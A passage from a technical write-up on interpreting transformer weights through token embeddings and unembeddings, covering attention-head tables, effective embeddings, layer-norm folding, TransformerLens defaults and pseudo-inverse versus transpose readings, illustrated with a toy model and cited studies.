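| Layer 18, head 1 | output-value | women / Marie, actresses / Anne | gender |
| Layer 19, head 4 | output-value | realise / Whilst, colour / Whilst | British spelling |
| Layer 17, head 6 | query-key | legal / sentencing, recruitment / recruits | law and recruitment |
| Layer 22, head 5 | query-key | Smith / ovich, Jones / inez | names and parts of names |

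These heads were chosen by hand, so the lists show that some heads have readable tables, but not how many do. Pairs that matched a token with itself were also removed from some lists. The top 50 entries can describe what a head does to very few tokens. For example, almost every pair in the British-spelling head's list includes *Whilst*.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, raise the same objection to top pairs in general, and add that tokens with long embedding vectors get high scores regardless of what the head does. They therefore choose the input tokens first. For each token, they divide the length of W_OV e by the length of its embedding e, which measures how strongly the head responds to that token's direction, and keep the 30 tokens with the highest ratios. Then they read the top five output tokens for each. In GPT-2 XL, the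 pairs chosen this way barely overlap with the overall top pairs. The average Jaccard similarity (shared pairs divided by all distinct pairs in the two sets) is 0.01.

Given these lists, GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. One head mapped *day* to *month*, *month* to *year* and *year* to *decade*.

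The stronger evidence comes from their tests of known relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. For an untied model they use the table with W_E on the input side and W_U on the output side. A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the second token is among the top few outputs for the first (the top 25 in most tests on Llama 3.1). To see whether the scores predicted behaviour, they ran prompts like "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, with each head made to attend only to the input word ("England" in this example), the correlation between the scores and the heads' behaviour was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. It was lowest for matching works to locations, at 0.44.

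Then they removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation. Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to zero, while its accuracy on control tasks did not fall. When they removed the same number of random heads instead, accuracy at naming capitals was 95%. The effect was less specific for other relations. Removing the heads for comparative adjectives cut accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%, but also cut control accuracy from 92% to 63%. Removing heads usually reduced accuracy less in the Llama 3.1 models.

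### The first MLP layer rewrites the tokens

The derivation of W_E v put everything that earlier layers add into r and ignored it. In GPT-2 Small, this is a serious omission from the first layer onward. McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from the stream immediately after the first MLP layer had added its output, and the model's loss on 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently get the token's identity from the MLP's output and hardly need the row of W_E.

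One possible reason is that GPT-2 is tied, so the same token vectors must work both for representing tokens in the input and for predicting them. The first MLP layer can convert these vectors into something more useful to later layers. McDougall and colleagues therefore replace each row e of W_E with the first MLP layer's output for e, which they call the effective embedding. Suppose this layer turned A into (3, 0) and C into (0, 2) in the toy model. A detector (2, 1) in a later layer would then score A at 6 and C at 2, whereas the original embeddings gave 4 and 6.

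No choice of M can make this correction, because the MLP is nonlinear. We have to change W instead, by running every token in the vocabulary through one layer. This requires no text, but we have to decide what to do with the first attention layer, which in GPT-2 comes before the MLP and mixes in information from other tokens. McDougall and colleagues switch that attention layer off. Pythia models don't have this problem because their attention and MLP layers work in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP layer receives only the token's embedding.

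With effective embeddings as the input side of the output-value table, the copy-suppression head looked consistent. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens whose scores fell most. On real text, the figure was 78.2% in cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token.

The attention side was less accurate. They took tokens to which the head paid a lot of attention and kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the effective embedding. The median change in attention was −0.09, which is large relative to the average of 0.21. They then tried a replacement that covers more layers. They ran the model with each position able to attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker, and used the residual stream just before layer 10. This modestly reduced the median change to −0.06, and some of what the head reads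 evidently comes from the surrounding text.

Applying the first MLP layer to the embeddings does not always help. Elhelo and Geva do this in every model they study except Llama-3.1 70B, where their results were better without it. The choice between W_E and effective embeddings has to be tested on each model, for instance by deleting the embeddings after the first layer, as McDougall and colleagues did.

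Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, handle the problem by breaking the first MLP layer into parts. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate one MLP layer, and each of its features has a read direction f and a write direction g. They call W_E f the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens in the de-embedding were *oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko* and *kowski*, all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

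To interpret a feature in a later layer, one can first take the inner product of its read direction with the write direction of each first-layer feature. This shows which first-layer features would excite it most, and those features can then be de-embedded. For example, a feature in layer 6 connected most strongly to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames such as *Burnett* and *Hawkins*. This method gives a few short lists with separate themes, whereas an effective embedding would give a single ranking. Its drawback is that a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces.

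### Detectors that no single token excites

All of these readings assume that a single token alone can activate the detector. In a later layer, attention heads may have brought in much of what v responds to from other positions. If one of these heads attends to a token with embedding e, it adds vᵀ W_OV e, scaled by the attention weight, to the detector's input. The tokens that most activate the detector through that head therefore have the largest entries in W_E W_OVᵀ v, which is the general formula with M = W_OVᵀ.

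Dunefsky and colleagues used this kind of route to work out what a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small responds to. They could see the feature's activations on prompts but hid the prompts' words from themselves. At the position where the feature fired, the contributing first-layer features had semicolons at the top of their de-embeddings. The feature also received signals through attention heads from features for years (1973, 1971, 1967), surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it detects semicolons inside citations, and confirmed this when they read the text, which included examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". W_E v alone could at best have pointed to the semicolon, so it could not have distinguished this feature from a detector for any other use of semicolons.

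A prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" is a similar case. The relevant features in layer 10 respond to two-digit numbers that one head in layer 9 brings forward from earlier in the sentence. They raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. The reader can't predict which of these features will fire from the current token, "17".

Even a complete set of such routes would only cover what tokens can express. Elhelo and Geva say their tables would probably miss idioms and positional features, and the tables would also miss a detector for, say, the third word of a sentence or the end of a subordinate clause. In their tests, heads sometimes changed function with the surrounding text. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation between table and behaviour fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt. For most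 relations, though, the surrounding text made little difference, and multi-token names usually worked about as well as single-token ones.

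## Folding layer-norm weights into the map

The derivations for write and read directions omit layer norm, apart from a remark that its gains belong in the middle matrix M. What goes into M differs for the two kinds of direction, and working it out takes a little algebra.

### The four steps of layer norm

*further comments*, a note in the documentation of the interpretability library TransformerLens, splits layer norm into four steps. Given a stream vector h, the norm

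1. subtracts the mean of the d coordinates from each of them,
2. divides the result by its root mean square (after step 1, this is the standard deviation of h's coordinates),
3. multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and
4. adds a learned vector, the bias.

As a formula,

LN(h) = diag(g) P h / ρ + β

where P is the d × d matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from its coordinates, ρ is the standard deviation, diag(g) has the gains on its diagonal, and β is the bias. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Gemma models use, has no mean subtraction and no bias. That leaves diag(g) h / ρ, where ρ is the root mean square of h itself.

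Only the division is nonlinear, because doubling h also doubles ρ and leaves the output the same. The other three steps are matrix multiplications and an addition, so folding them into the weights that come next doesn't change what the model computes.

Dividing by ρ scales all of a write direction's token scores equally, so their order doesn't change. The TransformerLens documentation suggests treating ρ as a constant, except when the components under study contribute a substantial fraction of the residual stream's length. Entropy neurons are another exception because they change the model's confidence through ρ.

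*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives some support for this advice. It tests attribution patching, a fast approximation to the effect of swapping one component's activation for another. On prompts about which of two people receives an object, the approximation was no better in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer norm than in the original. It should have improved if the division were the main obstacle to such approximations.

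### Folding the final norm into W_U

Putting the final norm in front of the unembedding gives

logits = W_U LN(h) = (1/ρ) W_U diag(g) P h + W_U β.

If a component adds a·u to h, it contributes (a/ρ) W_U diag(g) P u to the first term. The factor a/ρ is the same for every token, so the general formula with M = diag(g) P gives the ranking. Equivalently, one can leave u unchanged and fold the norm into W_U by multiplying each row elementwise by the gains and then subtracting the resulting row's mean.

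Suppose the toy model uses RMSNorm with gains (0.5, 2). The direction (2, 1) becomes (1, 2), and the scores of A, B, C and D change from 8, 7, 1 and 5 under the transpose reading to 4, 5, 2 and 1. The ranking changes from A, B, D, C to B, A, C, D. The gains can change a ranking only if they differ from each other, because equal gains rescale every score by the same factor.

Mean subtraction has a simpler effect. For a token with row w, it subtracts from the score the mean of u's coordinates times the sum of the coordinates of diag(g) w. It can change the order of tokens only if u's mean is not zero and this sum differs between tokens. In GPT-2 Small, it removes one of 768 dimensions, the one in which all coordinates are equal. Every component reads the stream through a norm that discards this dimension, so a write direction can have a large part along it that has no effect on the model but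 that an unfolded reading still includes.

In models with tied embeddings, folding also makes W_U differ from W_E, because only W_U contains the final norm's gains. So even in GPT-2, the same vector can get different readings as a write direction and as a read direction.

### Folding a layer's input norm into its reading weights

A neuron with input weights v and added constant b computes, before its nonlinear function,

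v·LN(h) + b = (1/ρ) (P diag(g) v)·h + v·β + b.

So the direction that the neuron compares with the stream is P diag(g) v, and the reading of v with the embedding matrix has M = P diag(g). The order of the two matrices is the reverse of the order on the output side: here the gains act first and the mean subtraction second. The gains are also different ones. In GPT-2, each layer has one norm before attention and another before the MLP, each with its own g, and the same folding applies to W_Q, W_K and W_V. With both ends folded, a head's output-value table becomes

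W_U diag(g_final) P W_OV diag(g_in) P W_Eᵀ.

If the toy neuron has v = (2, 1) and its input norm has gains (2, 0.5), its folded read direction is (4, 0.5). The scores are then 16 for A, 12.5 for B, 0.5 for C and 11.5 for D. This gives the order A, B, D, C, whereas the same vector as a write direction gave B, A, C, D after folding.

The norm's bias adds v·β to the neuron's constant b. This cannot reorder the tokens, but the score a token needs to make the neuron fire depends on both the bias and ρ. If v·β + b is negative, the score must exceed ρ|v·β + b|, so a longer stream vector makes the neuron harder to activate.

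In a W_E reading, ρ can also change the order of the tokens, because each token is an alternative input that produces its own stream vector and therefore its own ρ. At the output, all the scores come from one stream vector and share one ρ. For a first-layer neuron with v = (2, 1) and gains of 1 whose only input is the token's embedding, the raw scores of A, B, C and D are 8, 7, 1 and 5. Their values of ρ are 2.83, 2.24, 0.71 and 2.24. Dividing by ρ gives 2.83, 3.13, 1.41 and 2.24, so B overtakes A. When earlier layers have added much more to the stream than the token itself did, ρ varies less between tokens, and treating it as a shared scale is reasonable.

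open-machine's *gemma-4-E2B-FlashNorm* is a copy of a Gemma 4 model with the RMSNorm gains folded into the weights. At 32-bit precision, folding changed no logit by more than 0.00056, which is rounding error. Gemma 4 also normalises queries, keys and values inside each head, so the norm before attention is redundant. Removing that norm entirely changed the logits by at most 0.00068.

### Models that normalise what a block writes

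Gemma 2 has a further norm on the output of each attention and MLP layer, just before the output joins the stream. Suppose the neurons of an MLP layer have write directions u₁, u₂, … and activations a₁, a₂, … . The layer then adds

diag(g_out) (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / ρ_out

to the stream, so each neuron's effective write direction is diag(g_out) u, and the reading of u with the unembedding matrix has M = diag(g_final) diag(g_out). In the toy model, output gains of (2, 0.5) would turn (2, 1) into (4, 0.5), and the final gains of (0.5, 2) would turn that back into (2, 1). The order would be A, B, D, C again, and someone who folded only the final norm would get the wrong list.

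The divisor ρ_out depends on everything the layer writes at that position, so if all its neurons doubled their activations, the layer would add the same vector. Dividing by ρ_out doesn't change the token ranking for each neuron, but the size of a neuron's effect on the logits no longer depends only on its activation.

Some models, such as OLMo 2, normalise only the outputs of their blocks. Their components read the stream directly, so there is no input norm to fold and M is the identity for read directions.

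The TransformerLens source code, as reproduced in the test report *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, folds the weights of each layer's two input norms and the final norm, but not those of output norms. Anyone using that code to interpret write directions in Gemma 2 therefore has to multiply in the output gains separately. The code also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several MLPs and uses only some of them for a given token.

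### Passing a bare direction through the whole norm

Since model code already contains the final norm as a ready-made function, it is tempting to compute W_U LN(u) and skip the algebra. The logit lens does this to stream vectors, and for them it is the natural choice, because the final norm does act on a stream vector. For a single direction, the result is

W_U LN(u) = (1/ρ_u) W_U diag(g) P u + W_U β

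where ρ_u is the standard deviation of u's own coordinates. The first term is the folded reading. The second is a fixed list of token scores that has nothing to do with u, and every direction gets the same one. The model adds this list to its logits once, whereas this method adds it to the reading of every component. Its weight in the mix is arbitrary too, because dividing by ρ_u gives every direction the same size, however long or short it was in the weights.

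The bias also breaks the symmetry between u and −u. Without it, the list for −u is the list for u in reverse order, as it should be for singular vectors, whose sign is arbitrary. If the toy norm had a bias β = (2, 0), it would add 8, 6, 0 and 6 to the scores of A, B, C and D. Passing (2, 1) through the norm would then give 10.5, 9.2, 1.3 and 6.6, and passing (−2, −1) through would give 5.5, 2.8, −1.3 and 5.4. Token A would come first in both lists, although the folded reading puts B first for (2, 1) and D first for (−2, −1).

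In GPT-2 Small, the fixed list mostly ranks tokens by how common they are. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that the inner products of β with the token vectors had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the tokens' frequency in the training corpus. They then ran models on 5,000 texts with and without β, and compared the average prediction in each case with the corpus frequencies using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

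| Model | With the final norm's bias | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing the bias made rare words more likely and common words less likely. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bias's correlation with the word frequencies of the new texts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. They did not look at token lists for weight directions, but their results imply that in GPT-2 Small, applying the whole norm moves common tokens up the list for every direction and for its opposite. The larger models depend much less on the bias for word frequency, so the distortion there may be smaller or favour other tokens.

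Llama models use RMSNorm, which has no bias, so this shortcut gives the same ranking as folding. In models with full layer norm, the safe method is to apply the mean subtraction and the gains to the direction and leave out the bias.

*From Weights to Concepts*, a study of CLIP, passes each singular vector through the model's entire final layer norm, projects it into the space CLIP uses for both images and text, and then subtracts the average image embedding. The layer norm's bias contributes to every image embedding, so subtracting the average probably removes some of the distortion, though not exactly all of it.

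### Folding before or after the SVD

One can fold the gains into the weights first or apply them when reading the direction. The choice doesn't matter for a neuron, but it does for singular vectors, because folding changes the matrix and therefore its decomposition.

Suppose a head in the toy model has an output-value matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). Its strongest singular direction reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0). If the input norm has gains (0.5, 2), folding them in multiplies the first column by 0.5 and the second by 2, so the rows become (1, 4) and (0.5, −2). The strongest write direction is now about (0.91, −0.42). The gains act only on what the head reads, but they change the direction in which it writes. Under the transpose reading, the old direction gives B and D the same score of 3, while the new one gives D 3.1 and B 2.3. No later adjustment to M can recover the new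 direction from the old one, because they come from different matrices.

Folding before the SVD gives different directions than folding after it, because the SVD finds perpendicular directions and unequal gains don't preserve right angles. If the gains are folded in first, the read directions are perpendicular in the coordinates of the residual stream, where earlier components write. Otherwise, they are perpendicular in the coordinates after the gains have acted, which no other component uses. Folding first is therefore better for relating a head to the rest of the model.

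*From Weights to Concepts* folds the gains into W_Q, W_K and W_V, subtracts the mean from the reading weights and from each vector that a head writes, and then decomposes the matrix. It omits layer norm's division because dividing a vector doesn't change its direction.

The same choice arises on the output side for the final norm's gains. They are usually left with W_U, but one could instead multiply them into W_O before the decomposition, or take the SVD after mapping to the vocabulary. The three options give different write directions.

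### What TransformerLens does by default

Many published readings come from weights loaded with TransformerLens, which can fold in the layer-norm weights automatically. The library's reference page for its older model class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists the options of the loading function `from_pretrained`.

| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | True | folds the norms' gains, biases and mean subtraction into the weights that follow them |
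| `center_writing_weights` | True | subtracts the mean from every vector that a component writes to the stream |
| `center_unembed` | True | subtracts the average token row from W_U |
| `fold_value_biases` | True | moves the heads' value biases into one output bias for the layer |
| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | False | rewrites each head's matrices in an equivalent form based on the SVD |

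For RMSNorm models, the library folds only the gains. A second function, `from_pretrained_no_processing`, switches all five options off.

In the current version of TransformerLens, the new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the weights as their developers published them by default, and users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the call for the logit lens and for measuring components' direct effects on the logits, because raw weights give wrong results there. Two scripts that use different loaders can therefore decompose different matrices for the same head of the same model. Applying the gains by hand to weights that already contain them counts them twice.

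TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* computes singular vectors of heads and MLP weights. Its documentation warns that numerical instability makes results vary between devices and that the default settings do not reproduce Millidge and Black's original SVD post very well. It recommends looking at the demonstration notebook first. The documentation does not identify which default is responsible, but folding before the SVD is a likely candidate because it changes the directions. Unprocessed weights are therefore a better starting point for matching the post's lists.

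### How much folding changes a reading

Dar and colleagues apply layer norm to hidden states, the stream vectors that the model computes for a text, but not to weights. They argue that normalisation changes only the magnitude of an update, not its direction. That is true of the division, but the gains and the mean subtraction can also change the direction. Dar and colleagues concede that the norm should strictly be part of the projection, and report that leaving it out works well in GPT-2, but they don't compare the token lists with and without it. Omitting the norm does keep its bias out of the weight readings, whereas passing each weight vector through the whole norm would add it.

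Geva and colleagues found a 64.5% overlap between top-30 lists with and without a layer norm, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect in GPT-2. But a whole layer norm applies the gains, the mean subtraction and the bias together. Some of the difference may come from common tokens that the bias pushed up, so the figure doesn't show how much folding alone would change the lists.

The gains vary widely between models. *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm* (Liu, Costello and Costello, 2025), a company blog post, plotted the mean and variance of the gains in each norm of several open models. In Olmo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4, the values lay between 0 and 1. In Gemma 3, the mean for a single norm could reach about 300, and some means were negative. Gemma's code stores each gain minus one and adds the one back when the model runs, so a stored value of −0.2 means a gain of 0.8. Code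 that folds in the stored values without adding the one gets the wrong map, and a negative stored value can give a coordinate the wrong sign, which could change a reading drastically.

Liu and colleagues also found that the variance of the gains tends to grow with depth. Folding could therefore matter more in late layers, where readings with W_U are otherwise most reliable. But the effect on a ranking depends on the spread of the gains within one norm divided by their average, so gains between 270 and 330 affect it no more than gains between 0.9 and 1.1. Anyone can compute this ratio from the weights before deciding whether an unfolded reading is good enough.

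## The pseudo-inverse and the choice of inner product

Folding accounts for how the norms act on a direction, but it doesn't determine how to compare the resulting vector with the tokens. Most readings so far used plain inner products with token vectors, which measure similarity. Dar and colleagues derived a reading for read directions whose middle matrix is the inverse of the Gram matrix G, but they used the identity instead, which gives the plain inner product. The two matrices can produce very different token lists for the same direction.

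### Writing an inner product in terms of token scores

Take a tied model with a single token matrix W, and set layer norm aside, as Dar and colleagues do. A detector with read direction v computes h·v, where h is the stream vector. The logit lens suggests that the list of token scores Wh is often meaningful, so they wanted to rewrite h·v as an inner product of two lists of n numbers, with Wh as one of them. The other list has to be Rv for some matrix R with n rows and d columns. Since

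(Wh)·(Rv) = hᵀ(WᵀR)v,

the result equals h·v for every h and v only if WᵀR is the identity. Many matrices R satisfy this condition, because W has far more rows than columns. The Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse supplies one of them:

R = WG⁻¹, because WᵀWG⁻¹ = GG⁻¹ = I.

The scores for v are then WG⁻¹v, which is the general formula with M = G⁻¹. This requires G to be invertible, which it is if the token vectors span all d dimensions.

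These scores, c = WG⁻¹v, are also the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that combine the token vectors into v. By the same identity, Wᵀc = v, and Wᵀc is the sum of the token vectors, each multiplied by its entry in c. Any other coefficients that produce v can be written as c + z, where Wᵀz = 0. The inner product of c and z is (G⁻¹v)·(Wᵀz) = 0, so the sum of squares of c + z is that of c plus that of z, which is larger than that of c alone.

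In the tied toy model, G has 34 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For v = (2, 1), G⁻¹v is (2/34, 1/3), or about (0.06, 0.33), and the scores are B 0.51, C 0.33, A 0.24 and D −0.16. The token vectors weighted by these scores sum to (2, 1). The squares of the scores sum to 0.45, compared with 1.25 for half of A plus one C, which also gives (2, 1). The inner products ranked the tokens A, B, D, C, so C has moved from last to second.

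To check the rewriting of h·v, let the stream contain D's vector, h = (3, −1), so that h·v = 5. The token scores of h are 12, 8, −1 and 10 for A, B, C and D. Multiplying each score by that token's amount and adding the products gives 5. Using the transpose reading of v (8, 7, 1 and 5) in place of the amounts gives 201, which is 40.2 times the true value. Rescaling can't correct this, because the factor depends on h. For h = (0, 1), the true value is 1 and the transpose version gives 3.

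The derivation does not change the result for write directions, because Wu already lists what the component adds to the token scores. For attention heads, the pseudo-inverse appears wherever a matrix reads from the stream, so the exact output-value table is W W_OV G⁻¹Wᵀ, and the exact query-key table has G⁻¹ on both sides of W_QK.

### Where the two rankings part

If G is a multiple of the identity, the two readings differ only by a constant factor and always rank tokens alike. Otherwise they can rank tokens differently. The transpose reading multiplies the component of the direction x along each right singular vector of W by the corresponding singular value σ, while the pseudo-inverse reading divides by it. In the toy model the singular values are 5.8 and 1.7, so the components 2 and 1 become 11.7 and 1.7 under the transpose and 0.34 and 0.58 under the pseudo-inverse. Both readings give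 the same ranking for a direction along a single right singular vector.

The pseudo-inverse therefore amplifies the directions in which the token matrix has small singular values. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of these values are close to zero. If one singular value is a hundredth of another, the pseudo-inverse gives a component along the weaker direction 100 times the weight of an equally long component along the stronger one. A small error in the weights, or a small component that adjusts the model's confidence, can then dominate the list of tokens.

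*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) calculates the exact size of this effect for whitening image embeddings, a closely related operation that rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. For the image model CLIP ViT-L/14, the paper counts 95 leading directions out of 768, which carry roughly two thirds of the embeddings' norm. After whitening, their share is 95/768, about 12%, whatever the data. The pseudo-inverse reading also whitens, since it is the inner product of the whitened token vectors WG^(−1/2) with the whitened direction G^(−1/2)x.

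A common remedy is to add a small constant τ to the diagonal of G before inverting it, which limits how much the weak directions can grow. *Concepts Whisper* (2026), a study of concept directions in language models, includes such a ridge term. A very large τ gives the ranking of the transpose reading, and τ = 0 gives the pseudo-inverse reading. In the toy model, τ = 10 gives the order B, A, C, D, which neither reading produces. The token list therefore also depends on the choice of τ.

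### Why Dar and colleagues used the transpose anyway

People read only the top of a list, and the exact inner product needs all n entries. Dar and colleagues therefore asked for a matrix R that still works after truncation. Let keep-k leave the k entries of a list with the largest absolute values as they are and set the others to zero. They call R a keep-k robust inverse if

keep-k(Wx) · keep-k(Ry) ≈ x·y.

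Only tokens that appear in both truncated lists contribute to the left-hand side. For x = (3, −1) and y = (2, 1) in the toy model, the top two tokens of Wx are A and D, and the top two of the pseudo-inverse reading of y are B and C. The two lists share no token, so the truncated product is 0 instead of 5. The top two tokens of the transpose reading of y are A and B. Only A is shared with Wx, so the product is 12 × 8 = 96, which has the right sign but is too large.

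To compare the two on a real model, they drew 300 vectors from a normal distribution, computed both sides for every pair with k = 1,000, and compared them by cosine similarity. For GPT-2 medium, the average was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse. The description of the measure is odd, because the cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if their signs agree and −1 if they don't. Taken literally, the scores mean that the signs agreed for about 91% of pairs with the transpose and 55% with the pseudo-inverse, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The comparison would then test only whether the truncated lists preserve the sign of an inner product, which is easier than preserving its size.

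They repeated the comparison for k between 10 and 500, using random vectors, neurons' output weights and hidden states from running the model. The transpose did better for all three, though only slightly for hidden states. They write that the trend reverses at higher k, and the values they list for the reversal start at 512 and include 1,024. This seems to conflict with the scores at k = 1,000, where the transpose led by 0.83 to 0.10, because that lead can hardly disappear by k = 1,024. The list probably gives the range of their second plot, with the curves crossing somewhere further along, but they do not say where. The curves must cross for any model in which G is not a multiple of the identity, because with k = n nothing is cut and the pseudo-inverse is exact.

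Hidden states were again the exception, as the transpose continued to do well for them at high k. Dar and colleagues leave the reason open. Hidden states from the same model often share a large common component, which would make nearly all their inner products positive. Any map that preserves that component would then get the signs right.

GPT-2 base behaved much like GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 large, the curve for the pseudo-inverse fluctuated sharply as k changed, yet it was above the transpose's at most values. The paper recommends the transpose there too because it is more predictable. The evidence for the transpose is therefore good for GPT-2 base and medium, but for GPT-2 large the recommendation rests on a preference for stability.

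The test also measures only whether two short lists, one for a stream vector and one for a read direction, can replace the vectors when multiplied together. W_E v shows exactly which inputs excite a neuron, without any inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives the tokens that make up a direction, but it suits short lists badly because minimising the sum of squares favours many small coefficients over a few large ones. Sparse decompositions use a different rule that allows only a few tokens.

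### Passing hidden states between two models

Dar and colleagues did use the pseudo-inverse when nobody had to read the result. In their stitching experiment, they took the hidden states of GPT-2 medium and fed them into the last three layers of the GPT-2 base model that they had fine-tuned on film reviews from the IMDB data set. The stream vectors of the two models have different lengths, 1,024 and 768, but the models share a vocabulary. Call the token matrices W_A and W_B. They computed

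h_B = W_B⁺ W_A h_A,

where W_B⁺ = G_B⁻¹W_Bᵀ is the pseudo-inverse. The product W_A h_A turns the first model's hidden state into token scores, and W_B⁺ finds the vector in the second model whose token scores come closest to them, in the sense of least squares. The method involves no training on pairs of hidden states.

Three of 11 random seeds gave a classifier clearly more accurate than chance (50%), reaching about 70% on hidden states from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. The other eight seeds failed, so token scores can carry some information about sentiment from one model to another, but not reliably. Dar and colleagues did not run a version with the transpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much the exact inverse contributed.

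They also used token space to compare models in another way, with less ambiguous results. MultiBERTs is a set of 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random seeds. They projected the weights of two copies onto the vocabulary, correlated the resulting lists, and matched the layers with the highest average correlation (ignoring sign). For every type of weight they tried, each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other copy. When they correlated the raw weights instead, the matching looked random. Separately trained models use different coordinates for similar computations, and the token matrices convert between them.

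### A test of coordinates

The same arbitrariness exists within a single model. If the model has no layer norm, we can replace every stream vector h by Sh, for any invertible d × d matrix S, without changing what the model computes. To do this, we also have to change the weights that write to and read from the stream. Embedding rows e become Se and write directions u become Su. Read directions v become S⁻ᵀv, where S⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of S, and the unembedding rows change in the same way. Then v·h stays the same for every read direction, and so does every logit.

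A reading that describes what the model does should give the same list for both models. In an untied model, there are eight simple combinations to check:

| | Inner products with token rows | Pseudo-inverse reading |
|---|---|---|
| Write direction, W_U | W_U u stays the same | changes |
| Write direction, W_E | W_E u changes | W_E G_E⁻¹u stays the same |
| Read direction, W_E | W_E v stays the same | changes |
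| Read direction, W_U | W_U v changes | W_U G_U⁻¹v stays the same |

G_E and G_U are the Gram matrices of the two token matrices. The pattern arises because embedding rows and write directions transform with S, while unembedding rows and read directions transform with S⁻ᵀ. An inner product between vectors of different kinds stays the same because the two changes cancel. For vectors of the same kind, the changes don't cancel, so the inner product needs the Gram matrix to correct for them.

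Two of the four stable readings, W_U u and W_E v, are the ones already derived for write and read directions. Of the other two, W_E G_E⁻¹u gives the amounts of each token's embedding that add up to u, as if the component had written a mixture of input tokens. W_U G_U⁻¹v gives the weights the detector uses to add up the logits that the logit lens computes from the stream.

Suppose a change of coordinates in the untied toy model shrinks the second coordinate of the stream to a third. The second coordinates of the embedding rows also shrink to a third, and those of the unembedding rows triple, so the unembedding rows become A = (4, 0), B = (3, 3), C = (0, 3) and D = (3, −3). A read direction (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). Its inner products with the embedding rows are still 4, 2, 6 and −1, but its inner products with the unembedding rows change from 8, 7, 1 and 5 to 8, 15, 9 and −3. This changes the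 order from A, B, D, C to B, C, A, D, although the model's outputs are the same for every input. The pseudo-inverse reading W_U G_U⁻¹v is still B 0.51, C 0.33, A 0.24 and D −0.16.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a "diversity" condition, this is the only freedom at the output. It writes a model's prediction as the softmax of inner products between a final vector f(x) for the text and an unembedding vector g(y) for each token. If two models of the same width give identical predictions for every text, and one of them meets the condition, then an invertible matrix S relates their final vectors, and S⁻ᵀ relates their unembeddings. The condition is that the model's final vectors span all d dimensions, and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also proves this relation.

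When the condition fails, two equivalent models can differ by more than a matrix multiplication, because the parts of f(x) orthogonal to every unembedding difference can change without affecting any prediction. Marconato and colleagues show that vectors that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in an equivalent one. Only their components in the subspace that affects predictions are guaranteed to stay parallel. Models such as GPT-2 Small come close to this case because W_U maps a few directions almost to zero.

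Their theorem concerns exact equality. Two models trained on the same data would be related in this way only if both reproduced the data distribution perfectly. Marconato and colleagues point out that real models can't, among other reasons because their width is limited and because the softmax gives every text a probability above zero, including texts that never occur. The theorem still shows which comparisons can't be justified by a model's predictions alone.

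### What layer norm, tying and training rule out

Real transformers have layer norm, which breaks most of this symmetry. Folding absorbs the gains and the mean subtraction into the weights, but the divisor ρ remains, and it depends on the length of the stream vector. Shrinking one coordinate changes that length by a factor that varies with the input, so no adjustment of the weights can compensate. Exact symmetries must therefore preserve lengths, which leaves only rotations and reflections. With full layer norm, they must also map the direction in which all coordinates are equal onto itself or its opposite.

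For a rotation, S⁻ᵀ equals S, so the two kinds of vector transform alike and all eight readings stay the same. W_U v is therefore a well-defined property of a model with layer norm. If ρ varies little across inputs, however, a stretched model would behave almost the same as the original but give a different W_U v. How informative W_U v is about behaviour therefore depends on how much ρ varies.

Tying has a similar effect. After a change of coordinates, the embedding matrix is W_E Sᵀ and the unembedding matrix is W_U S⁻¹. If the two matrices were equal before the change, they remain equal only if S preserves lengths. A tied model therefore has a fixed notion of length in its stream even without layer norm, though an untied model with the same outputs could use a different one.

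Training also favours some coordinates over others. Weight decay penalises large weights, so stretching the model generally changes the penalty. Such pressures may well make W_U v informative in practice, and the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small is evidence that some components read predictions along unembedding rows. But this has to be checked for each component, whereas W_U u and W_E v follow from the model's computation.

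### The causal inner product

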